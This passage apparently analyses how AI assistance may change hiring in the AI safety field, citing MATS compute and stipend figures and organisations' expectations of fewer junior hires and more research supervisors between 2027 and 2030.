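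AI could increase or reduce hiring. If one researcher with AI can do the work of three, each hire is worth more, and a funder may want to pay for more people. A funder with a fixed budget may instead spend more of it on computing. MATS already gives each fellow US$8,000 a month for computing, compared with a stipend of US$5,000.

Organisations that spoke to MATS expect to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years of late 2025, or between 2027 and 2030. They expect to need more people who can choose good research questions and direct AI systems. If they're right, the field may hire fewer beginners just when it needs more supervisors, who start out as beginners. Headcount could then fall short of every forecast except the proportional one, even as research output keeps rising.
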